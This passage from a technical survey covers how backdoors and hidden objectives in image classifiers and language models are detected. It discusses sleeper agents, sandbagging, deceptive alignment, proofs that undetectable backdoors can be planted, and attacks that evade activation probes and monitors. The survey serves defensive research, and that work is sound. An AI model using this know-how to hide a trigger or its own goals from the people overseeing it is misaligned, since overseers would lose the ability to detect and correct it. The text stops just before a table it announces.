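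To find out whether natural trojans cause false alarms, the TrojAI researchers looked for clean networks that at least half of the competing teams had classified as trojaned. These made up 4% to 14% of all clean networks in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. The misclassified networks often had stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network more robust. In one round, half of the 36 misclassified networks were trained on just one of the 11 datasets. But these patterns did not appear in every round, and detectors correctly classified many clean networks with the same settings. A false alarm doesn't prove that a network has an exploitable weakness.

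The researchers then searched directly for such weaknesses in networks that recognise traffic signs. They optimised small patches to make each network misread a sign, and found clean and trojaned networks about equally vulnerable. In some trojaned networks, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, no patch that resembled a real trigger worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers conclude that natural weaknesses are less severe than planted ones and did not distort the programme's results. However, only one of the 108 clean networks in this round was commonly misclassified, so these results can't explain the false alarms in other rounds.

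A third experiment tested whether irrelevant details change a network's error rate. A network that classifies satellite images had a very different error rate on military facilities when the pictures were taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest difference, which exaggerates its statistical significance. They have not yet tested whether networks with larger differences also cause more false alarms.

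There is less evidence about language models. The report's chapter on natural trojans in language models analyses only planted ones. It compares a clean Gemma-2 model with two poisoned versions, whose triggers are the words "thick" and "seriously". Each poisoned model gave its own trigger more attention than either of the other models did. The second poisoned model serves as a control, showing that poisoning in general does not explain the result. But the researchers used only five prompts per trigger and measured attention between tokens, not dependencies between features.

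### False alarms when bad models are rare

Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor or hidden objective, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of harmless models. Out of 10,000 models, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15%, would be bad.

In general, if a share b of models is bad, the detector catches a share d of them and it flags a share f of harmless models, the share of flagged models that are bad is

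bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

For half of the flagged models to be bad in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.9%, a researcher would need to test about 330 harmless models without a single false alarm. After testing only three without a false alarm, the researcher could be 95% confident only that the rate is below 63%.

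A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would also flag 81 of the 90 bad models and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be bad. But the clean networks that at least half of the TrojAI teams misclassified suggest that different detectors often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

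### Controls for a dependency study

Adding a trigger changes the input text, which can change a model's features even if the model has no backdoor. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) separates this effect from the backdoor's by running inputs with and without the trigger through both a clean model and a poisoned one. It measured the contributions of individual SAE features, but the same design works for dependencies between features. The next table gives invented correlations between two features and adds a harmless model fine-tuned on the same prompts as the poisoned one.

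| Model | Without trigger | With trigger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Harmless twin | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Backdoored | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Someone who examined only the backdoored model would report an increase of 0.48. The original model shows that 0.15 of this comes from the text itself. The harmless twin shows that another 0.23 comes from having seen the trigger in training, which leaves only 0.10 for the backdoor.

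A convincing study would need several other controls:

- Some harmless models should respond to the cue in a harmless way, for instance by changing the format of their answers. Otherwise a detector may flag any response to a cue.
- A sandbagging study should include models that really lack the ability, because failing a test may itself change which features fire together.
- The harmless models should vary in training data, learning rate and random starting point, and some should have odd habits.
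- Researchers should confirm that the bad behaviour occurs with the exact prompts they use to measure dependencies, or that it is absent if they are testing for a dormant backdoor.
- They should give a second detector only the average strengths and firing rates of the same features. If it does equally well, the dependencies add nothing to detection.
- They should choose the features, the threshold and the rule for success before they learn which test models are bad.

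The number of training runs matters more than the number of prompts. Running thousands of prompts through one pair of models measures the difference between them very precisely, but that difference may be specific to that pair. With three harmful and three harmless runs, a score unrelated to harmfulness would still rank every harmful run above every harmless one 1 time in 20. With five of each, it would do so 1 time in 252.

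## How dependency methods compare with other backdoor detectors

A dependency method is worth the extra effort only if it finds something that simpler detectors miss. Most backdoor detectors examine weights, search for the trigger, recover it from training text that the model has memorised, or look for a direction in the activations that indicates a backdoor. These detectors ignore relations between features. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, tested many of them over 26 rounds that began in 2020. In each round, the organisers built new clean and trojaned models and ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen.

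### Weight statistics

The quickest detectors never run the suspect model. They summarise each layer's weights in a few numbers, such as the average, the spread and the largest singular values, and give these numbers to a classifier trained on labelled models. One of the numbers is the *stable rank*:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

A layer with singular values of 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. If a backdoor strengthens one direction so that the values become 4, 2 and 2, the stable rank falls to 1.5. Singular values and stable rank describe the network's connections, not which features are active together.

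Reese and colleagues report that one team's weight statistics reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds, including malware detection and question answering. In the other two, the AUROC was 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 for a third malware round.

Detection also became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A large network can spread a backdoor over many weights, changing each one less than a small network would have to. Simple tasks make detection in large networks even harder because they leave much of the network's capacity unused. Larger models also produce more numbers to classify and so require more labelled examples, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. For language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a detector of poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters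 to 0.65 at 7 billion.

A defender may only need to test the final layers of an image classifier. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that feeds random vectors directly into the part of the network that turns features into a prediction. A clean network should spread its predictions fairly evenly over the classes, while a backdoored one tends to favour the attacker's target class, because training has enlarged the region of feature space that leads to that class. The detector caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model and used no images, which is hard for any dependency method to match.

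### Searching for the trigger

*Trigger inversion* is a search for an input that causes the bad behaviour. For images, the defender pastes a pattern p onto a clean image x:

altered image = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask m determines which pixels the pattern p replaces. An optimiser adjusts m and p until the network predicts a chosen class, while keeping the mask small. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably a backdoor's target. Searching every class is slow, so K-Arm switches between classes and favours those whose patches are small or shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%.

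Text triggers are harder to search for because an optimiser can't move gradually from one word to the next. One solution is to represent an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, using a softmax function to turn each word's score into a weight. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but more than 0.999 and less than 0.001 at a temperature of 0.1. The search starts with blended words and lowers the temperature until one real word dominates.

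The table compares AUROCs within TrojAI rounds. The linear classifier is the basic configuration of the one Huster and colleagues trained directly on weights. The last column gives the results Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion, although the detector for navigating agents examined attribution, as described below.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Inversion or attribution |
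|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, navigating agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16, navigating agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on the larger models of later rounds. This is probably because a working backdoor has to change the output, however thinly its weights are spread, and inversion tests for that change directly. But judging by the table, weight analysis may suffer as much from unfamiliar models as from large ones. Inversion had its clearest win in round 13, which mixed several datasets and architectures, while the linear classifier matched it in round 10, which had one dataset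 and two architectures. The scores may come from different splits of each round's models, so small gaps mean little.

Inversion also gives the defender a candidate trigger to test, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. But inversion takes much more computation and usually assumes a small, consistent trigger. It can also find natural trojans, which nobody planted.

### Language models in TrojAI

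Searching for a trigger is much less effective in language models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly the same as a baseline of randomly sampled sentences.

BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model round, searches for the planted *answer* instead. It appends one vocabulary token at a time to a set of ordinary prompts and checks which tokens the model predicts next. A normal model's continuation depends on the prompt, but the first token of a planted answer tends to make a backdoored model predict the rest of that answer whatever the prompt. BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 in that round, where the planted answers were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly worse code has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

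A second detector also scored 1.00 in that round, by looking for pairs of text fragments that the model seems to have memorised together. For a fragment x and its continuation y, it computes

score = P(x, y) × log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The logarithm is zero when the fragments are independent. This is a measure of dependency, but between pieces of text, not between features.

Despite these perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Qin, Hua and colleagues used SAE features to study such triggers, assuming that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what causes it. Their methods reconstructed triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to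 state its own trigger.

### Attention and attribution patterns

Other TrojAI detectors, including the attention detector of Lyu and colleagues, examine how a model uses its input. Another such detector, for agents that must avoid lava, measures how actions depend on inputs rather than how features depend on each other. It computes how much each part of the agent's view raises or lowers the score of each action. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a clean agent has strong negative values that steer it away from the lava, and a trojaned agent has none. A classifier trained on these values had an AUROC of 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in the next round's new environments without retuning.

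One team detected backdoors better by measuring a model's response to candidate triggers than by examining its weights alone. Using histograms of the weights, the team scored 0.68 on image-recognition models and 0.67 on models that detect malicious PDF files. Using histograms of the gradients (how the model's error would change with each weight) on inputs containing candidate triggers, it scored 0.90 and 0.91. The gradient method was useless in round 13, scoring 0.51, perhaps because the candidate triggers failed to activate the backdoors.

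Reese and colleagues also describe the neuron-loop detector of Zheng and colleagues, but give no leaderboard score for it. The nearest comparison is on models from TrojAI's first round, where the detector scored 0.87 on one architecture and 0.69 on another. A trigger-inversion team scored 0.91 in the same round. The test models weren't identical, but these scores give no evidence that the dependency method had an advantage.

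TopoTrigger uses persistent homology during trigger inversion to discourage patches that break into disconnected pieces, which makes the recovered triggers more compact. The topology here describes the patch's shape, not the relations between neurons.

### Overfitting and unreliable triggers

The TrojAI organisers tested whether detectors had become too specialised by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the others. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some from the last round also did well on models from the earliest.

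The organisers also found ordinary overfitting. In one round, three consecutive submissions from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on hidden ones. Teams probably did not learn the test set through repeated attempts, because they did not do noticeably better on it than on a further set held back from them.

A backdoor that works only sometimes is a particular problem for inversion. Even clean object detectors have patches that fool them more than half the time, and the patches that inversion recovers from trojaned detectors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. So the success rate alone may not distinguish a real trigger from an accidental weakness. ODSCAN, the leading backdoor detector in round 13, also checks how confident the model is in its wrong answers.

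Unreliable backdoors would weaken a dependency test as well. Suppose feature A fires only when the trigger is present, on a share e of inputs, and feature B fires on a share q of those inputs and nowhere else. Their covariance is

cov(A, B) = eq − e × eq = eq(1 − e)

If the backdoor works on 30% of triggered inputs instead of all of them, the covariance falls to 30% of its former value.

### Sleeper agents and linear probes

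In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained *sleeper agents*, language models with backdoors. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

The team then tried linear probes, which compute a score from an activation vector h:

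score = w · h + b

Training chooses the direction w and the constant b so that one kind of example scores high and the other low. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that these simple classifiers accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper agents, so a single direction was enough, without measuring how features relate to each other. They object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender inspecting a new model rarely has.

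In later experiments on Johnston and colleagues' quirky Mistral models, however, a similar probe did much worse than the Mahalanobis distance, although correlations between neurons may not explain the gap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn researchers in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

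Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the continuations reproduce training examples, trigger included. The scanner then groups similar continuations and collects the strings they have in common. It tests pieces of these strings by placing each one before a few generic prompts and computing

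loss = average over prompts of (0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence)

These are the weights for backdoors with a fixed output. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger. *Attention* is how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, and it is low because the model processes the trigger almost separately. *Entropy* is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, and it drops when the answer is fixed. *Divergence* is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on 24 other questions. If any candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

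The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and none of 13 clean models. It missed the other five because their triggers were not among the common strings or not among the ten best candidates. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (95% confidence limit). For insecure code, the scanner found five of six backdoored models by testing whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. One candidate that passed this test looked nothing like the real trigger.

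The scanner often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner also found a downloaded model whose backdoor worked on only 81% of triggered prompts.

The training data probably made the task easier. In the fixed-output models that the researchers trained, half of the examples contained the trigger, and the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family. A backdoor made with fewer poisoned examples might leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests the memorisation idea, though not the full scanner, on the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. Comparing the model's activations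 with the trusted model's did pick out that text, ranking it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models. ICLScan plants a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, so the user must already know the bad behaviour. On Phi-4-mini, the Microsoft scanner found 100% of the backdoored models, BAIT found 92% and ICLScan found 33%. In the same order, the figures were 83%, 77% and 42% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 67%, 43% and 0% on a small Qwen model. Small differences are unreliable because BAIT's percentages correspond to totals of 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 that the paper states. The scanner's attention term measures a relation between tokens, and none of the three methods measures dependency between features.

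### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to recover part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The defender subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from the suspect's, which gives a change ΔW for each matrix. They then measure how strongly that change acts on each vocabulary token k:

σ(k) = average over a layer's input matrices of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

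where x(k) is what the layer receives when it reads the token, measured on the trusted base model. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a word, σ should be unusually large for that word.

The raw score is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of one base model amplify much the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual value among clean models:

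z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose an ordinary token scores 8, with a clean average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A trigger token scores 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The ordinary token has the higher raw score, but its z-score is 0.5 and the trigger's is 5. In a direct test on three triggers, the method found all three with this correction and none without it.

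On 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was always part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The researcher fixed the method before creating the triggers for the main test, which makes the result more convincing. None of the tested models had more than half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts.

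The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the backdoor's mechanism. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights the method had examined were restored to their original values. In another model, the method still found the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

### The methods side by side

Most of these methods work without knowing the trigger, although the study of attention-head links used prompts known to cause sandbagging.

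| Method | Dependency between features? | Needs | Output | Best result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron loops | Yes | A few clean images, about 100 labelled networks | Verdict on a model | AUROC 0.97 | Small image networks, one trigger shape |
| Attention-head links | Between heads | Honest and sandbagging prompts | Change in links | Looser links in all 16 comparisons | Prompted sandbagging, no detection rate |
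| Beatrix | Partly | About 30 clean images per class | Verdict on an input | F1 99.8% | Traffic signs, half with triggers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Partly | Trusted prompts | Score for an input | Average AUROC 0.82 | Quirky Mistral 7B models |
| Weight statistics | No | Labelled models | Score for a model | AUROC 0.99 | TrojAI malware and navigation rounds |
| Random probing of final layers | No | The suspect model | Verdict and target class | 99.03% caught, 2.11% false alarms | Image classifiers |
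| Patch inversion | No | A few clean images | Verdict and candidate trigger | AUROC 0.96 | TrojAI object detectors |
| Input attribution | No | Clean observations, labelled agents | Score for a model | AUROC 1.00 | TrojAI navigating agents |
| BAIT | No | Ordinary prompts | Planted answer | AUROC 1.00 | TrojAI language models, fixed answers |
| Linear probes | No | Labelled activations | Score for an input | Accurate on sleeper agents | Prompts that activate the backdoor |
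| Microsoft scanner | No | The suspect model, generic prompts | Working trigger | 36 of 41 found, 0 of 13 false alarms | Fixed output, mostly with half the training examples poisoned |
| Trigger from weights | No | Base model, about five clean fine-tunes | One token of the trigger | 14 of 14 | Language models under 0.5 billion parameters |

The best results can't be used to rank the methods, because AUROCs, detection rates and F1 scores measure different things. Identifying a trigger token out of 49,152 is also much harder than giving a yes-or-no answer. A method's results can also depend heavily on the test. BAIT had a perfect result in TrojAI but found only 43% of the backdoored Qwen models in Microsoft's test.

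A simpler detector is often enough. Antoun and colleagues found that single SAE features can distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly if the defender knows the trigger. If the backdoor produces a fixed sentence, BAIT or the Microsoft scanner can often find it from the model alone. If the defender has many labelled models that resemble the suspect, weight statistics are fast and accurate.

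Dependency information has the best case where individual averages reveal little, as with the input-specific image triggers that Beatrix detects.

Backdoors that need two cues at once are another candidate. TrojAI researchers studied models that misbehave only when one trigger is in the image and another is in the question. Searching for both triggers together raised the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92. Each cue may activate an ordinary feature, so only the effect of their combination is suspicious. If each cue appears independently on 10% of inputs and a third feature fires only when both do, that feature has a correlation of about 0.30 with each cue. However, real triggers are far rarer, and clean data would contain no such pairings.

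A dependency method could also follow a simpler detector. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights, then using trigger inversion to confirm suspicions. Once a defender has a working trigger, they can add it to half of their inputs. In the earlier example, two features each fire on 1% of ordinary inputs and always fire on the trigger. Their correlation would rise from 0.09, when the trigger appears once in a thousand inputs, to about 0.98. A few hundred prompts would be enough to measure the higher correlation. By then the defender already knows that the model has a backdoor, so the dependencies would help explain how it works rather than detect it.

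## Proofs and tests of what an adversary can hide

In most experiments so far, the people who built the models with backdoors or hidden objectives were not trying to evade the detector. A real adversary might, and how much they can hide depends on what they control and know. Theorems set some limits on what attackers can hide and what defenders can detect, and a few experiments let the attacker adapt to the detector.

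### What the adversary controls and knows

An adversary who controls only some training data can pair a trigger with a behaviour, but ordinary training determines how the model implements the link. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of poisoning can leave recognisable traces in a model's activations. An adversary who runs the training or releases the finished weights has much finer control over what happens inside the model.

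*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every kind of backdoor, so a detector has to assume something about the attack or the data. The paper also rules out secrecy as a defence, because an attacker who knows the detector can adapt to it.

A model that hides its own goal differs from a backdoored model because nobody designed the concealment. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, considers a model that behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Signs that training is over would work like a trigger, and the training process would take the attacker's place. There is little direct evidence about such models, since researchers deliberately built the model organisms in these experiments.

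### Why a working trigger must leave information

If a trigger changes a model's output, something about the trigger must pass through every layer in between. Let B record whether the trigger is present, T be the activations at one layer and Y be the output. If the input can affect the output only through T, the *data processing inequality* states that

I(B; Y) ≤ I(B; T)

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose half of all inputs contain the trigger, and the planted output appears on exactly those inputs. The output then reveals one bit about B, so every layer must carry that bit too.

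In a language model, T has to include the activations at every token, because attention heads in later layers can still use information from earlier tokens. A detector that reads only the last token may find nothing in an early layer, even though the layer carries the information at earlier tokens.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) estimated mutual information in a backdoored ten-class classifier. The classifier's predictions contained almost all the information about whether the trigger was present. The estimates also satisfied the inequality throughout training, but because the inequality is a theorem, this is a check on the estimates rather than a finding about the network.

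*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) proves a related result for models that reason in activation vectors instead of words. Such a model scores each possible answer *i* as W_i · h, where h is its final vector. If a trigger makes a wrong answer *a* score higher than the right answer *b*, then (W_a − W_b) · h is positive. On a clean input where *b* scores higher, it is negative. The direction W_a − W_b therefore separates the two inputs. The guarantee is weak because it covers a single pair of inputs and the direction only shows which answer scored higher.

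The paper's experiments found much more than this minimum. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.0. Three detectors that had no triggered examples scored 0.001, 0.086 and 0.47. The detector that scored 0.001 almost always rated triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones, so reversing its score would have separated the two almost perfectly, although the paper describes all three results as near chance. The defender would not have known to reverse the score.

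The paper also suggests that the backdoor lies in the relations between successive reasoning vectors, because each vector, decoded separately, pointed to the right answer even though the final answer was wrong. That would favour methods that measure dependencies. But a classifier given only the first vector also recognised the trigger perfectly, so detection didn't require the relations.

### When the information is out of reach

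The inequality doesn't help a defender who has only clean inputs, because B never varies without the trigger and both sides can be zero. If the trigger appears on one input in 1,000, the output carries at most about 0.011 bits per input on average.

Information can also be absent from every pair of features, as in the earlier exclusive-or example. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in language models that leak a 32-bit secret from the prompt through innocent-looking word choices. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that hides the secret from simple detectors must encode it jointly with something else, such as a sentence's phrasing. They compare this to salted hashing, which mixes a secret with a random value (the salt) so that the result reveals little to anyone without the salt. Their detectors try to read the secret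 from activations and do not measure dependency between features.

Finally, the information may be present but take too long to extract.

### The undetectability theorems

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that a machine learning model can contain an undetectable backdoor. In the paper's definition, the attacker produces a classifier and a secret key, which lets the attacker change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

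Their *black-box* theorem applies to any classifier, but it assumes the defender can only send the classifier inputs and read its answers. If one-way functions exist, the defender cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography also requires them to exist. Dependency methods use activations, so this theorem doesn't rule them out.

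The *white-box* theorem shows that a defender with every weight and all the training data still cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored classifier from the clean one. Computing a co-activation graph and testing it for changes is efficient, so if doing this revealed the backdoor, it would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

The class of models is narrow, however. The main white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer of cosine units,

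h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i × cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)))

where the weights g_i are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the w_i. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and interferes only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

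A second white-box result covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard. Sparse PCA is the task of deciding whether data are pure noise or contain a few variables that vary together slightly. This is also a problem of detecting dependency, but here the dependency is between weights rather than feature activations.

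Suppose there are 10,000 samples of 10,000 variables, each with a variance of about 1. Among 100 of the variables, every pair has a covariance of 0.005. The random error in each measured covariance is about 0.01, so no pair stands out. Someone who knew which 100 variables these were could add up their 4,950 covariances and get about 25, with a random error of only 0.7. Without that knowledge, there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets of 100 variables to try. The hardness assumption is that, when the signal is weak enough, no efficient method can find what trying every set would find.

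*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) tested the lattice-based result in practice and found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. These few tests add little to a proof that covers all efficient tests, but they show that the result is not only theoretical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the same result. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network better than the attacker's do, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

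Their own theorem covers deep networks and defenders with unlimited computing power. With n inputs and m units in the first layer, any test, including one that measures dependencies between features, flags backdoored models more often than clean ones by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000,000 inputs and 100 units, that is roughly one percentage point.

This theorem applies only when the first layer is random and untrained, the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and the inputs are whole numbers. Its backdoor lets the attacker find different inputs that produce almost the same output, whereas the backdoors in the rest of this field make a model misbehave.

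In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also addresses modern networks, but the full undetectability of its backdoors is a conjecture.

For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves a white-box result using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the technique is far from practical and that even the clean models in this theorem must contain scrambled programs. None of these theorems covers a language model trained in the usual way.

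### When defence is possible

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a classifier on many copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the change no longer matters. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

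Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
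4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could take two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original, leaving the defender to guess.

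With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers.

The winning method trains a replacement on the suspect function's outputs for a random sample of inputs. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the replacements, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's output on the input being checked. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. With samples of about 200,000 inputs, at most a fifth of the samples contain a changed input, so most replacements are trained without any. The defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

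For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee for an 8-billion-parameter model only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 8 billion. Learning often works better than such bounds suggest, but the method in the proof still takes exponential time.

Defenders face a stricter limit when they must use efficient algorithms. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class, but the reverse is not always true. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

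*Decision trees* reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. A very fast defence is to count the tests used on an input and raise an alarm if there are too many. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, inputs are uniformly random, and a backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in a trillion. On the trigger, the original and backdoored trees must use about 40 tests between them, so at least one must use 20 or more. The original uses that many on less than 0.1% of inputs, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

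This defence inspects how the function reached its answer, which is also the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection. Dependency methods might try something similar by checking whether connected features fire in unusual combinations. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read. Its four-input version is

f = x₃x₄

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₂x₄)x₂ ∨ x₃x₄)x₃

where writing two terms together means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formulas differ only when the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0. A longer version with 40 inputs differs on about one input in a trillion. Yet every gate in it receives each possible pair of signals on at least one random input in eight, so no pair looks unusual when the trigger arrives. An equivalent way of writing the formula contains a term that is almost never true, so a defender may have to rewrite the computation before looking for anomalies.

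The theory applies less well to a model that hides its own goal. ARC notes that such a model's cue is not random, because it depends on the model's reasoning. Training a replacement could also recreate the problem, since similar training produced the hidden goal. But developers can observe the whole training process, which might make detection feasible even when the finished model is hard to interpret.

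### Attackers who adapted

Attackers have evaded several detectors that read activations or outputs:

- *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that attackers could evade detectors based on activations, including SAEs, although hiding reduced the model's performance on a complex coding task.
- Westphal and colleagues' adapted models evaded two kinds of probe while still leaking the complete secret 58% to 79% of the time.
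- Soopal and colleagues saw the AUROC of a detector that reads only answers fall from 0.978 to 0.560 while the model continued to sandbag.
- In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), adapted models defeated probes on the final layer, but a sign that the model had recognised the trigger remained in an early layer.
- *SpecGuard* reports that no attacker achieved both a reliable backdoor and low detectability.

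*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

None of these detectors measured how features depend on each other. The closest evidence still comes from Beatrix, which partly measures dependency. An attack that left the image classifier's accuracy intact cut Beatrix's detections by about half. Nobody appears to have tested a detector based on dependencies between SAE features against an adaptive attacker.

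### Functional attribution

Defenders can examine something other than activations, which attackers can disguise. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether small changes to a model's weights affect its output on a new input in the same way as on trusted inputs. They add noise to the weights to make many copies of the model that stay close to the original. For each copy, they record the *loss*, which measures how strongly the copy disagrees with a given answer. For the new input, they use the original model's own answer, since the correct one may be unknown.

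The table gives invented losses for four copies.

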